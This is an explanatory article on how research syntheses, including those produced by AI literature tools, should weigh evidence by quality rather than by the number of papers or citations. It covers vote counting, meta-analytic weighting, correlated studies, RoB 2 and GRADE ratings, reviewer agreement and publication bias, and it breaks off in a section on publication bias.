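# Weighting evidence by quality rather than volume in AI-generated research syntheses

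## What is the difference between weighing evidence and counting it?

Evidence synthesis is the practice of drawing one conclusion from many studies of the same question. Doctors, policymakers and scientists depend on it because single studies are often small or flawed, and the next one may contradict them. Artificial intelligence tools now do much of this work, which people used to do by hand. They search the research literature, summarise what they find and combine it into an answer, often within minutes. Such a tool may give weight to a claim according to how often researchers have published, cited and repeated it, rather than how good the evidence for it is, and this error is hard to spot from the answer alone. Volume-driven salience is the prominence a claim gains from that repetition, whatever its support.

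The standard for judging these tools is the systematic review, which follows a written protocol to find, appraise and combine all studies on a question. Cochrane, which prepares such reviews to inform decisions about health, expects reviewers to fix their eligibility criteria before they start, which makes it harder to pick studies that suit a conclusion. Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, describes most of the methods as variations on a weighted average. The estimate therefore depends largely on how the studies are weighted.

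A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarise and answer questions. On its own, it answers from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them, so it can draw on recent papers and cite them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes more elaborate systems, which King calls agentic. They split a goal into subtasks, search for information, check their intermediate output and change their plans, commonly using separate components for literature search, analysis and criticism.

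Suppose a user asks one of these tools whether ibuprofen relieves depression. The tool turns the question into search queries and runs them against an index of papers, which may return hundreds of records. The tool ranks these, keeps a dozen or two, and gives the model their abstracts or selected passages. The model then writes a few paragraphs with references. The tool assigns no weight to any paper unless its designers have built in a step for it.

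### Vote counting

Without weights, the natural fallback is vote counting, which means judging a question by how many studies or papers fall on each side. The conventional version uses statistical significance. A result is significant if data at least that extreme would be rare, usually occurring less than 5% of the time, if the effect did not exist. The reviewer sorts the studies into three piles (significantly for, significantly against, and not significant), and the largest pile decides the answer. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call this method "unacceptable" in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook.

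Their main complaint is that vote counting treats a study too small to detect an effect as a vote that there is none. A textbook section titled *Why vote-counting is bad* illustrates this with three imaginary studies of ibuprofen and depression. All three estimate that the drug lowers symptoms by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Only the first study is large enough for that difference to be statistically significant, so "no effect" wins by two votes to one, even though one of the non-significant studies found a larger effect than the significant one. Vote counting makes a reader less confident that the drug works after the second and third studies, when they should make the reader more confident.

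Adding more studies does not fix this problem with vote counting. A study's power is the probability that it will reach significance if the effect is real. If the typical study has power below one half, it will probably miss a real effect, and the more studies there are, the more likely it is that most of them missed it. Viechtbauer (2016) credits Hedges and Olkin (1985) with the result that vote counting fails to find a true effect as the number of low-power studies grows without limit. McKenzie and Brennan cite a 1998 paper by Hedges and Vevea for the same paradox, but note that it does not arise when studies are large and effects are at least moderate.

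When studies each have 40% power, the chance that a majority of them will be significant falls as studies are added, from about 32% with five studies to 15% with 25 and about 2% with 101. Pooling the data tends to make detection more likely as studies are added. If the same five studies estimate one common effect, a combined test at the usual 5% threshold detects it about 97% of the time. *Power analysis for random-effects meta-analysis* contains the general proof that, when studies share a single true effect, the pooled test has more power than any of the individual studies.

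Statistical power of about 40% occurs in real research. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a synthesis of research on how situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around you) relates to task performance. The median sample in the 38 papers analysed was 24 people, which gave a single test about a 41% chance of reaching significance. The earlier synthesis nevertheless overestimated the relationship. It gave a paper the full score if at least one result was significant, so a paper with one significant result in ten scored the same as a paper with ten in ten. It also averaged only the significant or nearly significant correlations, which produced a figure of 0.46. A meta-analytic model of all 241 reported effects gave 0.29. Counting by significance can thus hide a real effect or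 inflate one, depending on how the synthesis treats nonsignificant results.

When studies report too little for a better method, McKenzie and Brennan accept counting how many effects show benefit and how many show harm, regardless of statistical significance. A reviewer can then test whether the split differs from the even one expected by chance. The count still doesn't measure the size of the effect, and a study of 20 people counts the same as a study of 20,000.

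They also point out that reviewers often count votes without noticing. Phrases such as "most studies found" or "3 of 10 studies showed improvement" are informal vote counts, and the reader usually cannot tell what rule the reviewers used to sort the studies. Such phrases are also common in written summaries, the kind of text an LLM produces.

### Six studies, several answers

The choice between counting and weighing evidence matters a lot in this made-up example. Five small studies each find an effect of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.25. One large study finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The standard error measures how far chance alone is likely to move an estimate from the true value, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

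Each small study has an interval from 0.01 to 0.99, which just excludes zero, so each is significant. The large study's interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15, which includes zero. Counting significant results therefore favours an effect by five to one, and counting directions favours it by six to nil, since all six estimates are positive.

The basic method of meta-analysis gives each study a weight equal to 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting, and it makes the pooled estimate as precise as possible. A small study gets 1/0.25² = 16. The large study gets 1/0.05² = 400. The pooled estimate is

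(5 × 16 × 0.50 + 400 × 0.05) / (5 × 16 + 400) = 60 / 480 = 0.125.

The large study has 83% of the weight, and the combined effect shrinks to a quarter of what the five small studies reported. The interval for the combined effect, 0.04 to 0.21, still excludes zero.

This calculation, called a fixed-effect analysis, usually rests on the assumption that all six studies are estimating the same quantity. A random-effects analysis drops that assumption. It supposes that the true effect differs from study to study, perhaps because the patients or the doses differ, and it estimates the average of those effects. To do so it needs the between-study variance, written τ². The oldest common recipe, from DerSimonian and Laird, starts from the weighted scatter of the results around the pooled estimate:

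Q = 5 × 16 × (0.50 − 0.125)² + 400 × (0.05 − 0.125)² = 13.5.

If the studies differed only by chance, Q would average 5, one less than the number of studies. Here it is 8.5 higher. The formula in the textbook chapter *Meta-analysis* calculates τ² by dividing this excess by Σw − (Σw²/Σw), where w is each study's weight. The divisor here is 480 − 336 = 144, so τ² is 8.5/144, or about 0.059.

Each study's new weight is 1 divided by the sum of its own variance and τ². For a small study that is 1/(0.0625 + 0.059), or about 8.2. For the large study it is 1/(0.0025 + 0.059), or about 16.3. The large study now has about twice the weight of a small one, down from 25 times, and the pooled estimate rises to 0.37.

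| Analysis | Estimate | 95% interval | Large study's share of the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed effect | 0.125 | 0.04 to 0.21 | 83% |
| Random effects | 0.37 | 0.11 to 0.63 | 28% |
| Small studies set aside | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 100% |
| Large study set aside | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0% |

The choice of τ² estimator hardly matters. RevMan, Cochrane's review software, now defaults to a different one, restricted maximum likelihood, which gives a τ² of about 0.042 and a pooled effect of 0.36 on these six studies.

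There is a good argument for the random-effects answer if the six studies took place in six different settings and the effect truly varies between them. The large study, however precise, is then informative about only one setting and should not dominate an average across all of them. Deeks and colleagues give this as the reason why small studies gain weight under the model. But the small studies may differ from the large one because they had weak controls, or because of publication bias, which arises when studies with some results are more likely to be published than others. In that case, Deeks and colleagues warn, a random-effects analysis makes the effect of the bias worse. The average is right only if the biases happen to cancel, and they think that unlikely.

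Suppose a reviewer finds that the five small studies are at high risk of bias, meaning their design or conduct is likely to have distorted the results. Excluding them leaves the large study's estimate of 0.05, with an interval that includes zero. Now suppose instead that the five small studies were careful experiments, and the large study was a biased analysis of routine medical records in which sicker patients were more likely to get the treatment. Then the answer is 0.50, and the fixed-effect analysis has given 83% of the weight to a study that should have had none. The six estimates and six standard errors are the same in both cases, so no calculation using only those numbers can distinguish between them.

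Inverse-variance pooling weights studies by precision, not quality. The standard error describes random error, which shrinks as a study grows. Bias, which Cochrane defines as systematic error, can account for an entire finding, and a larger sample does not remove it. Assessing bias requires reading how each study was done. Risk-of-bias tools are designed for this, as is GRADE, the most widely used formal system for rating certainty of evidence.

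Pooling can also give volume too much influence. As τ² grows, the weights become more nearly equal, and the random-effects estimate moves towards the plain average of the six results, 0.425. Adding small studies also raises the estimate. If another five appeared with the same estimate of 0.50, the random-effects result would rise from 0.37 to 0.42. The fixed-effect result stays closer to the large study's estimate, but it would still rise from 0.125 to 0.18, and 25 such small studies together would match the large study's weight. If the small studies share a flaw, each new one moves the pooled estimate further from the truth, while its interval may get narrower.

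Deeks and colleagues give no formula for choosing between the two analyses, and they consider both problematic when small studies consistently show larger or smaller effects than large ones. In that case, they suggest that reviewers might present both, present neither, or test how the result changes when the small studies are left out. When there are enough studies, they also recommend a prediction interval, which covers the range of effects to expect in a new study similar to the old ones. For the six studies, it runs from about −0.34 to 1.08. This range shows the disagreement among the studies much better than 0.37 alone, although they advise against relying on it when small and large studies diverge as they do here.

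### When volume is evidence

The number of studies still matters. Each of the five small studies only just reached significance, but if they are sound and independent of one another, together they provide strong evidence of an effect, with a combined estimate of 0.50 and an interval of 0.28 to 0.72.

Bayes's theorem makes the point general. The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Each result multiplies the odds on the claim by its likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

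log(final odds) = log(initial odds) + the sum of the log likelihood ratios.

Suppose the odds on a claim start at 1 to 10 and five independent results each have a likelihood ratio of 3. The combined ratio is 3⁵ = 243, which raises the odds to about 24 to 1 in favour. In this case, more results do mean stronger evidence, as a naive reader would expect.

Two conditions have to hold, and the first concerns quality. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) stress the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a convincing result when the claim is false. If a method is so loose that a positive result is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so even a hundred such results add no evidence.

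The second condition is independence, which means that once you know whether the claim is true, knowing one result should not help you predict another. Published papers often fail this condition. Several may report the same study, meaning the trial, experiment or dataset from which a paper draws its results. Others use the same measuring instrument or software, and so share its errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones.

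That smaller number has a simple formula in the simplest case. Take n results with equal precision, where the errors of any two have correlation r. If σ² is the variance of one result, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For fully independent results the variance of the average would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of studies:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

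The effective number of independent results equals n when r = 0 and falls to 1 when r = 1, as when ten papers report one number from one trial. At r = 0.5, ten results count as about 1.8 independent ones and a hundred count as 1.98. More results can't raise the total above 2, because the formula's upper limit is 1/r. Kamitani and Shirakawa note that even with a weak correlation of r = 0.1, the effective number is about ten whether one runs 100 trials or 1,000.

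If the errors of the five small studies have a correlation of 0.5, the studies amount to 1.67 independent ones, and their combined weight in the fixed-effect analysis falls from 80 to about 27. The pooled estimate drops from 0.125 to 0.08, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.17, so it is no longer significant, even though no study has been judged biased. The odds change too. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's model, with normally distributed errors, the expected log likelihood ratio grows in proportion to the effective number of studies. Five results with a likelihood ratio of 3 each then multiply the odds by roughly 6, compared with 243 if they were independent, and the claim that started at odds of 1 to 10 is still more likely false than true.

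Correlated errors most weaken the inference people find most natural, that a unanimous answer is true. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation with 14 advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong together on about one in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the hidden variable that determines each adviser's errors, this rises to about one in 2,000, and at 0.5 to about 1.5% of questions. The advisers are simulated, so these are not error rates for any real set of AI tools, but the steep increase follows from the arithmetic.

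Statisticians have methods for handling dependent results, and skipping them is risky. In the simulations in *Six ways to handle dependent effect sizes in meta-analytic structural equation modeling*, ignoring the dependence was among the approaches with the highest power but also among those with the highest false-positive rates, so the apparent power was worth little.

The weakness of the effective number is that reviewers seldom have a measured value for r. In an easy case, ten papers that report the same result from one trial count as one study, provided somebody notices the shared trial. Ten trials by separate teams using the same faulty questionnaire are harder to place. They count as somewhere between one study and ten, and to decide where, a reviewer has to know how the questionnaire fails and how much each result depends on it.

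## How do formal reviews grade evidence, and how far can the grades be trusted?

Systematic reviewers grade evidence in two stages. They first read each study to judge how likely it is that its design or conduct distorted its result, for example through an unsound questionnaire or patients who were not comparable. They then rate how much confidence the whole body of evidence deserves on each outcome, such as death or pain. For randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, Cochrane recommends a tool called RoB 2 for the first stage. Cochrane expects all its reviews to use GRADE for the second stage.

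### Risk of bias in a single result

*Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes RoB 2 as a fixed set of five domains, each covering one way bias can enter a trial.

| Domain | What the reviewer needs to know |
| --- | --- |
| Randomisation process | Did chance decide who got which treatment, and could the people enrolling patients foresee the next assignment? |
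| Deviations from intended interventions | Did patients or carers know the treatment, and did care depart from the plan because of the trial? |
| Missing outcome data | Does the trial have results for nearly everyone and, if not, do the missing results probably differ from the rest? |
| Measurement of the outcome | Was the method sound, and did the people measuring know who had received what? |
| Selection of the reported result | Did the researchers pick this number from several measurements or analyses after seeing the data? |

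Reviewers are supposed to apply the tool to each result separately, because the same flaw can matter for one outcome but not another. If the staff who assess patients know who received the drug, that knowledge may bias their ratings of pain, but it will hardly affect a count of deaths. Many published reviews instead give each trial a single rating, according to *Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor* (2022).

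Within each domain, the reviewer answers a few "signalling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. An algorithm converts each combination of answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

In an imaginary trial of ibuprofen for depression, a fifth of the patients never return for the final interview. Reviewers ask whether the trial has outcome data for nearly everyone, and it does not. They then ask whether there is evidence that the gap left the result unbiased, and there is none. They also ask whether a patient's return is likely to have depended on how depressed they were. It probably did, since the most depressed may have stayed at home. With these answers, the proposed judgement for this domain is high risk.

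Reviewers need knowledge from outside the paper to answer some questions. If a paper doesn't say how staff concealed the order of assignment, Higgins and colleagues think a reviewer may still reasonably answer "probably yes" to the question about concealment when the trial was a large one run by an experienced unit for a regulator.

The overall judgement is at least as bad as the worst domain rating, so perfect randomisation and blinding cannot compensate for the missing patients in the ibuprofen trial. A result with some concerns in several domains may also be judged at high risk if together they substantially lower the reviewer's confidence. Reviewers can override the algorithm for a single domain or for the overall judgement, but they have to write down why.

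### Certainty in a body of evidence

More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted GRADE. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version that Cochrane uses. It defines certainty as how confident a reviewer can be that an estimate is close to the quantity of interest. GRADE's handbook uses "quality of evidence" and "strength of evidence" interchangeably with "certainty". In 2025 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, published a simplified version called Core GRADE in a series of seven papers.

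Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, starting from the study design. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low because of confounding: patients who choose a treatment, or have it chosen by their doctors, may differ from other patients in ways that affect the outcome. Reviewers who assess non-randomised studies with a newer tool, ROBINS-I, start at high instead, but should generally then lower the rating by two levels because the studies weren't randomised.

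From there the reviewer considers five reasons to rate down. A serious problem usually costs one level and a very serious one two levels.

The first reason is risk of bias, which draws on the judgements of individual studies. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, tell reviewers to look at how much weight the high-risk studies carry in the meta-analysis. If they carry more than about 55% or 65% of it, the reviewer usually pools all the studies and rates down. If the low-risk studies carry a substantial share, the reviewer compares the two groups. If the results are similar, the reviewer keeps all the studies and does not rate down. If they differ, the reviewer uses only the low-risk studies. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by an average of 1.0 day in three low-risk trials (1,288 patients) and 4.4 days in six high-risk trials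 (359 patients). The reviewers based their conclusion on the low-risk trials alone.

Inconsistency means the studies give widely different results and the reviewer cannot explain why. Indirectness means the studies address a somewhat different question from the review's. They may have enrolled mostly people with diabetes when the question concerns everyone with heart disease, or measured a blood marker when patients care about heart attacks.

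Imprecision depends on the confidence interval and on what the reviewer wants to know. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asks reviewers to choose a threshold first. It can be zero, if the question is whether the treatment works at all, or the smallest difference that patients would consider important. In one meta-analysis, corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. The interval excludes zero, so reviewers would not lower the rating of the evidence that the drugs save some lives. If only a reduction of at least 10 deaths per 1,000 would matter, the interval includes effects too small to be important, and reviewers would lower the rating.

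Publication bias is the hardest of the five to judge because reviewers have to guess at unpublished studies. Sometimes a regulator's files reveal them. Guyatt and colleagues cite a comparison of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if they were positive. A reader who counted papers would therefore have found 48 apparently positive trials and 3 others, while the agency's split was 38 to 36.

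Without such files, reviewers look for indirect signs. They can plot each study's effect against its precision to check whether small studies with unfavourable results seem to be missing, although the statistical tests for this need at least ten studies and have been criticised for both false alarms and misses. They can also check who funded the studies. Guyatt and colleagues cite a review of flavonoids (plant compounds) for haemorrhoids that found 11 trials, all small and all sponsored by industry. They regard that pattern as a reason to consider rating down the evidence, even though the 11 trials agree.

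Schünemann and colleagues also give three reasons to rate evidence up, which apply mainly to non-randomised studies: the effect is large, more of the treatment goes with more of the effect (a dose-response gradient), or all plausible confounding would have hidden the effect rather than created it. Core GRADE keeps only the first two. It suggests considering one level up for an effect that at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels up for a fivefold difference, because confounding is unlikely to explain effects that large. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which would justify rating up one level.

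A dose-response gradient can mislead, however. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

The two versions can differ on when to rate evidence up. *Vasomotor Symptoms and Their Association with Depressive and Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), a review of observational studies of menopause, started its evidence on depression at low, lowered it one level for risk of bias and raised it one level for a large effect, which returned it to low. Under Core GRADE, reviewers would consider the upgrade only if the studies had no such problem with bias, so the same evidence would stay at very low.

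The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low, and it determines how the reviewer words the conclusion. In Core GRADE, the reviewer writes that a treatment "improves" an outcome when the certainty of the evidence is high, "likely improves" it when moderate, and "may improve" it when low. When the certainty is very low, the reviewer writes that the effect is very uncertain.

### Rating one outcome

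A Cochrane review of probiotics for children taking antibiotics, an example from Schünemann and colleagues, shows how the steps fit together. Antibiotics often cause diarrhoea, and four trials with 624 children tested whether probiotics prevent it in those over five. About 9% of children given probiotics had diarrhoea, compared with 11.2% of those not given them. The relative risk was 0.81, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.21.

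The evidence comes from randomised trials, so its rating starts at high. The trials lost many children to follow-up, which puts them at high risk of bias and takes the rating down to moderate. The reviewers recorded no serious inconsistency or indirectness. On imprecision, they noted that few children had diarrhoea and that the interval included both appreciable benefit and appreciable harm. If the groups were of equal size, the percentages imply about 63 cases in all, far below the 400 that Schünemann and colleagues mention as a rule of thumb. Imprecision takes the rating down to low. The reviewers did not downgrade further for publication bias, so they conclude that probiotics may decrease diarrhoea in this group.

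The estimate is an absolute reduction in diarrhoea of 2.2 percentage points, with an interval from a 5.3-point reduction to a 2.4-point increase. Under Core GRADE's rules, reviewers can reach different conclusions from these numbers, depending on how large a difference they think would matter to families. The thresholds of 2 and 3 points here are only illustrations.

| Threshold | Claim under assessment | Levels lost for imprecision | Final certainty | Conclusion |
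| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any difference | Probiotics reduce diarrhoea | 1 | Low | They may reduce it |
| 2 points | The reduction is important | 2 | Very low | Very uncertain |
| 3 points | There is little or no benefit | 1 | Low | They may have little or no benefit |

If the threshold for an important effect is 2 points, the estimate just meets it, but the interval includes both important harm and important benefit, so reviewers usually lower the rating by two levels. If the threshold is 3 points, the estimate falls short of it, so the reviewer instead rates the claim that the effect is unimportant. A reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell which claim was rated.

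### Where the number of papers comes in

GRADE's criteria do not include the number of papers that support a claim. Schünemann and colleagues tell reviewers to avoid citing the number of studies as a reason for imprecision. Imprecision depends on the width of the confidence interval and the number of participants and events. In the probiotics review, the evidence on side effects was rated low although it came from 11 trials, while the evidence on diarrhoea in children under five was rated moderate with seven.

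A precise estimate does not guarantee a high rating either. In a Cochrane review of compression stockings on long flights, six trials found that stockings reduced swelling by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 4.9. The review still gave this evidence a low rating because the researchers had not validated the scale and the people using it knew who had worn stockings.

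More studies can still affect the rating indirectly. They add participants, which narrows the confidence interval and reduces imprecision. They may also reveal inconsistency, whereas a single study can't be rated down for inconsistency because there are no other results to compare it with.

The number of studies can also affect a review's result through the weights. Suppose that in the earlier example of six imaginary studies, the five small ones, with an effect of 0.50, are at high risk of bias, while the large one, with an effect of 0.05, is not. In a fixed-effect analysis, the small studies carry 17% of the weight. Under Core GRADE, the reviewer would then compare the two groups, see that they differ, and rely on the large study alone, without rating down for bias. In a random-effects analysis, the small studies dominate, with 72% of the weight. The reviewer would then pool all six and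 report an effect of 0.37, with a lower rating to warn readers but no correction to the estimate. Adding five more flawed studies of the same size would raise their share of the weight to 82%.

### How well trained reviewers agree

Every step so far has called for judgement, so two careful reviewers may reach different ratings. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

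kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer uses each rating. If two reviewers each rate half the trials low risk and half high risk, they will agree on about 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for less agreement than chance. *Risk of bias and reporting completeness of randomised controlled trials* (2019) lists the common labels for kappa values: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above 0.80.

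Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the trials get the same rating. In *The effects of suspension-supported training on dynamic balance capacity in stroke patients* (2026), two reviewers applied RoB 2 to 12 trials. They agreed on 11 of the 12 for both missing data and selective reporting, but kappa was 0.84 for the first and zero for the second. Kappa is zero when one reviewer gives all 12 trials the same rating and the other differs on one, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 11 out of 12. Kappa is therefore easier to interpret when the raw agreement is reported with it.

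The best-known test of RoB 2 found low agreement between raters. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently assess the main outcome of 70 randomly chosen trials. Kappa for the overall judgement was 0.16. Among the domains, agreement was highest on the randomisation process, at 0.45, and lowest on deviations from the intended intervention, at 0.04 for trials that measured the effect of being assigned to a treatment. The other three domains fell between 0.22 and 0.30. The raters took an average of 28 minutes per result, and Minozzi and colleagues judged the tool demanding even for people with substantial experience of systematic reviews. Agreement may be harder to reach because the worst domain determines the overall judgement, so a disagreement in any one domain can change it.

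Preparing for a specific review can improve agreement between raters, but it takes many hours. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) again used four experienced raters, this time on 16 trials from a single Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. When the raters first assessed five of the trials, kappa was −0.15. The team then wrote instructions on how to answer each signalling question for this disease and this drug. The first exercise and the instructions together took about 40 hours. When the raters assessed the same five trials again, kappa rose to only 0.11, but it reached 0.42, which is moderate agreement, on the other 11.

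Reviewers also often disagreed when using the older Cochrane tool that RoB 2 replaced. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (2014) compared Cochrane reviewers' ratings of 108 physical therapy trials with an outside panel's and found an overall kappa of 0.02. The Cochrane reviewers rated 66 trials at high risk of bias, and the panel rated 31 at high risk. Most of the difference came from trials that the panel rated "unclear", an option that RoB 2 removed.

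Raters agreed much more on some questions than on others. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* (2019) compared ratings of the same trials in different reviews. Kappa was 0.82 for whether staff had concealed the order of assignment and −0.04 for the blinding of participants and personnel. A paper often states the method of concealment outright, but whether a lack of blinding biased the result is more a matter of opinion.

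These disagreements also appear in published reviews. *Inconsistencies in risk of bias scores* (2024) compared ratings for 38 studies of occupational health programmes that had an overall rating in more than one systematic review. Only five studies received the same rating every time, and another five were each rated high, moderate and low risk in different reviews. Some of these differences may come from reviewers using different tools or assessing different outcomes, rather than judging the same facts differently.

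Raters seem to agree somewhat better when they use GRADE. In a 2005 pilot study by Atkins and colleagues, 17 people rated the same prepared summaries of evidence on 12 questions, and kappas ranged from 0 to 0.82. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (Mustafa and colleagues, 2013) tested a later version with raters who had completed two training exercises. The raters first gave an overall impression of 16 outcomes and then applied GRADE to them. The reliability of a single pair of raters rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7, where 1 is again perfect. Students and members of the GRADE working group did about equally well. GRADE's structure seems to help a good deal, at least among people who have just trained together.

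Reviewers usually work in pairs and settle their differences by discussion, so a published rating should be less erratic than one person's first attempt. It is still a poor standard for judging a language model's ratings. If two trained people agree at a kappa of 0.16, a model that agrees with one of them at 0.16 does about as well as a colleague would. A model that closely matched one team shouldn't be expected to match the next. Even high agreement between reviewers wouldn't show that their ratings were correct, because they can make the same mistake.

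### Scores, hierarchies and thresholds

If reviewers took the simpler approach of giving each study points for its good features and weighting it by the total, their conclusion about a treatment could depend on which scoring scale they chose. *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (Jüni and colleagues, 1999) tested 25 such scales on 17 trials that compared a newer form of heparin with the standard one for preventing blood clots after surgery. Each scale was used to separate the good trials from the poor. With six of the scales, the newer drug had no significant advantage in the good trials but did better in the poor ones. With seven, the reverse was true. With the other 12, good and poor trials gave similar results.

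The total scores had no significant association with the size of the effect, but whether assessors knew which drug a patient had received did. Trials whose assessors knew exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by about 35% on average. Jüni and colleagues concluded that reviewers should examine such features one by one.

RoB 2 follows that advice in part. It doesn't use points, and *RoB 2* (2019), the paper that introduced it, proposed grouping studies for analysis by their overall judgement. Core GRADE does the same when it compares high-risk and low-risk studies. But the problem of arbitrary cut-offs remains. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that rated a trial at high overall risk on different grounds: one required a single bad item, another two out of seven, and the third three out of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two bad items reasonable and a higher one questionable.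 They also write that we do not know how often a risk of bias produces actual bias and "are unlikely ever to know."

GRADE also resembles a short scoring scale, since it subtracts a level for each serious concern, whatever the concern is. The main argument in its defence is that reviewers must state the reason for each subtraction, so a reader who thinks the loss of patients to follow-up in the probiotics trials doesn't matter can restore that level.

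Another objection is to the starting levels, which rank randomised trials above all other evidence. In *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright accepts that a well-run trial can establish that a treatment worked in the people it enrolled. But she argues that whether it will work elsewhere depends on knowledge the trial does not supply, such as how the treatment works and what else has to be in place. She gives an example in a later book with Jeremy Hardie. An experiment in Tennessee found that children learned more in small classes, but when California cut class sizes across the state, it saw little of the benefit, partly because it had to find many teachers and classrooms quickly.

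GRADE covers part of this under indirectness, but only as a reason to rate evidence down. Understanding the mechanism is not among its reasons to rate evidence up. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial supports that caution. Doctors had been giving certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The mechanism was plausible, but when the trial tested the drugs against placebo in the late 1980s, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. This is a reason to test mechanisms in trials, but it doesn't answer Cartwright's point that someone applying the result in a new place also needs to know the mechanism.

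Jacob Stegenga, also a philosopher, argues in *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014) that reviewers should stop ranking evidence by study design, because many features determine how informative a study is and a careful observational study can be better than a careless trial. Defenders of GRADE can reply that design sets only the starting grade, which can fall to very low for trials and rise to high for other evidence. Guyatt and colleagues add that some questions need no comparison group. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation of the bowel in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. These events hardly ever happen in a 30-day period to people who haven't had a colonoscopy, so Guyatt and colleagues regard such a study as high-certainty evidence of harm.

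This reply works well for large effects but less well for modest ones. An exposure that truly raises the risk of a disease by 30% will never reach the twofold threshold, however many careful observational studies find that increase. Without a convincing dose-response gradient, that evidence would stay rated low under Core GRADE. For harms that researchers cannot ethically test in a trial, the rating may never rise above low.

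Strict standards can also leave a reviewer with almost no evidence. A review of the antibiotic azithromycin for gum disease found four trials that measured bleeding gums within three months, but only one was at low risk of bias. That trial had 28 patients, and its interval ran from 9 percentage points less bleeding to 20 points more, which is too wide to be useful to dentists. The reviewers pooled all four trials, found a reduction of 6.65 points, and lowered the certainty rating because the three high-risk trials carried 85% of the weight. Guyatt and colleagues approve of this choice. It gives dentists a usable estimate, but the estimate comes mostly from trials the reviewers considered unreliable, and that warning is easily lost when someone quotes the number without the rating.

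## How does a claim become prominent in the literature and in AI search?

Reviewers can grade only the evidence they find, which depends on what other researchers have published, cited and repeated. For example, three recent papers support the claim that people with low blood levels of vitamin D are more likely to be depressed. All three use data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey that interviews and examines thousands of people in each two-year cycle. In a fourth paper, Diaz-Amaya and colleagues analysed data from the same survey and found that the link disappeared after they adjusted for diet and food security.

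In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) consider the three papers unsound and the fourth more thorough. On Google Scholar, they found a citation ratio of 30 to 2 in favour of the three. A tool that counted papers would therefore favour the link by 3 to 1, and one that counted citations would favour it by 15 to 1, although all four papers draw on one survey.

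### Publication bias

The first distortion comes from unpublished results. Nobody knows how many teams looked for a link between vitamin D and depression in NHANES, found none and didn't publish. For antidepressants, Turner and colleagues counted the unpublished trials in their 2008 comparison of 74 trials, described earlier. Nearly all the positive trials appeared in print, but of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive.

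Those rates suggest what the literature on a drug that does nothing could look like. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of it, and 5 come out positive by chance.

| Result of the trial | Trials run | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive by chance | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Not positive | 95 | 29 | 8 | 58 |
| Total | 100 | 34 | 8 | 58 |

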